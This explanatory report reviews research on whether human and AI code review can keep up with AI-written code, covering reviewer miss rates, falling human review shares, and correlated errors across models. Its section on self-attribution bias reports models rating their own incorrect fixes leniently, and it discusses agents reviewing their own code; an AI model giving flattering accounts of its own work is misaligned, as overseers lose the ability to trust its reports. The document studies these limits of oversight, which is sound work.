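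McAleese and colleagues warn that most of the code in their study was short and that CriticGPT couldn't work with several files. They also note that a complex bug can be spread across many lines and hard to locate or explain, and they didn't study such bugs. Their results support the idea that an AI can help people judge part of a codebase, but they didn't test whether people can combine such judgments to assess the whole.

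*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with over 200 engineers reviewing real changes, in which an AI assistant cut average pull request review time by 23%. The assistant may have helped the engineers find the relevant code sooner, or they may have trusted it and read less. To tell these apart, researchers could plant cross-file faults in a large program and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without AI help.

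### What later reviewers catch

Trębacz and colleagues say that earlier critics, including CriticGPT, were designed for simpler tasks and are unsuitable for everyday use. Giving their own reviewer more computation mostly made it better calibrated and reduced false alarms.

Newer reviewers still miss a lot. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models judge 90 agent-written changes to Django that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. After running stricter tests and checking the results, the researchers counted 55 changes as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the whole repository and write their own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix.

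| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much less common. Across all settings, the models rejected a correct change in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. Most rejections of wrong changes named the actual defect, so the models weren't guessing.

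A reviewer like this is useful but misses many faults. About 17% of the Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong by the stricter tests. If Opus accepts 45% of those and 91% of the correct ones, about 9% of the changes it accepts will be wrong, roughly half the rate without review.

The real miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks, so a reviewer who accepted one of them could have been right. Without those 32, the evidence that more effort helps is no longer convincing for any of the three models. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, which develops a tool that uses AI review.

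*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. The adopted AI suggestions also added more code and complexity than the adopted human ones. The lower adoption rate could mean that the AI suggestions were wrong, or that many of them were minor.

### Does review fall behind as AI writes more code?

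A company can get more code from agents by paying for more computing power, but its programmers have limited time to read it. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the code. A change could conflict with any existing part of a program, so doubling the size of a codebase about doubles the number of places where each change could cause a problem. And a person who didn't write the code starts out knowing less about the rules that connect its parts.

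The most detailed evidence comes from a company that set out to double the number of pull requests per engineer. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as AI-written. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

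| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because there were many more pull requests, these shares imply that the number with no human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11). The number with written human comments also rose, by roughly two-thirds, but much more slowly than the total number of pull requests.

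The codebase also grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million. If every change could affect every part of it, reviewers would have about five times as many possible conflicts to consider (3.1 × 1.6). That is an upper limit, because most changes affect only a few places.

Quality didn't obviously fall. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say their measures miss many defects. A fault like the one in `import_balances` might not appear for weeks, and a programmer would probably fix it with an ordinary change instead of reversing the original. The developers may also have used AI more for safer changes.

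This was also a single company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and strongly encouraged their use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found more mixed results in open-source repositories for AI research. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use were formally reviewed by someone other than the pull request's author. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very active contributors may account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", the most automated group, was below 30%.

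### The LeadDev survey

In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey covered 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in that result. The answers also describe people's impressions rather than measured performance.

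Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 58% said reviewers understand what a change is for but not every detail, and 11% said reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects, and reviewers need that context to find faults that depend on other files.

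Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. However, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually checks what an AI reviewer reports. Checking the reports removes false alarms but doesn't catch faults the AI didn't report. The same division of work limited the teams in the CriticGPT study.

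One response is to reserve human attention for the riskiest changes. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, ledgers, permissions and database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area. But 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. If the shop sorted changes by file, `import_balances` might not reach the engineer responsible for the ledger, because it doesn't change any ledger code.

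### Is checking easier than writing?

There are also good reasons to think review can keep up with AI-written code. Companies can add AI reviewers as easily as AI writers, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review spread faster than human review declined. AI review is also cheap, at an average of about nine cents per Opus review in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. The two searches for vulnerabilities in Firefox suggest that reviewers also improve as the models do.

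If both writers and reviewers improve, fewer faults could get through even as the volume of code grows. Suppose writers make half as many faults per change and the share that reviewers miss also halves. With 3.1 times as many changes, missed faults would still fall by about a fifth (3.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.775). This assumes the remaining faults are no harder to find, but they may be, because a better writer probably eliminates the obvious ones first.

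The deeper argument is that checking code takes less work than writing it. Leike and colleagues draw a comparison with routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding one can require an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly.

This comparison fits a reported bug well. If an AI reviewer says that returning a $5 mug adds $500 of credit, a person can try it and see. But approving a change means accepting that no input, order of events or calling function will make it fail, which no single example can show. Leike and colleagues also propose having a second agent search for a counterexample, so that the person judges only what it finds. The approval is then only as reliable as the search, and in the Django experiment even Opus at high effort missed 45% of the changes counted as wrong.

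Code is easier to check when the correct behaviour is available for comparison, as in the Bun rewrite. New software often lacks such a reference, so the hard part is working out what the user wanted. According to a blog summary of *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team now considers it harder to verify that an agent's code matches the user's intentions than to produce the code.

### Do models go easy on their own code?

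A model that reviews its own work might be too lenient. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to fix bugs and then rate whether their fixes were correct. When a model saw its code in a new conversation, it had a 99% chance of rating a fix that passed the tests above one that failed. This fell to 92% when it rated the code later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. The models were more lenient in these last two cases, mostly toward incorrect code.

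Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, so the problem seems to come from continuing the same conversation. Teams can largely avoid it by starting a new conversation, although *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found no significant benefit from doing so.

The 99% figure is consistent with the Django results. Khullar and colleagues counted a fix as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests, while every wrong change in the Django experiment had already passed such tests. Reviewers may easily recognise code that fails ordinary tests but still struggle with faults those tests miss.

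Other evidence also suggests that favouritism is a fairly small problem. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's, 63% and 64% of the time. Much of Claude's preference was for code with written explanations, and no model showed a significant preference for its own code after the researchers standardised the style. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model can prefer its own answers because they are better, which some earlier studies didn't take into account.

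### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An impartial reviewer can still miss a fault for the same reason the writer made it. If two reviewers each miss 45% of faulty changes and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about 20% of them (0.45²), but if they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer won't catch anything the first missed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, it simplifies to

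share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). When the researchers compared how 15 models judged simple factual claims, one method gave an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If those values applied to code review, replacing one of the two reviewers with a model from another family would reduce the faults that both miss from 29% to 27%. Keeping the same family but lowering each reviewer's miss rate from 45% to 35% would reduce them to 20%. Choosing better reviewers could therefore matter more than choosing different ones.

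More accurate models may also share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

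Programs written by different models also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment that had used human programmers. They collected 48 programs that various agents had written from the same specification, and ran each on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The researchers traced many of these shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

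Having three programs vote on each answer still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the average would have been less than one if the programs had failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all three.

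Song ran the closest test of reviewing itself, a small one with 150 errors planted in 30 items that a Claude model had written. The items were code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different ones.

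Even AI reviewers from different companies can misinterpret the same unclear request in the same way. For example, the request for a loyalty scheme didn't specify whether spending includes postage. Someone at the shop could answer that question in far less time than it takes to review the code.
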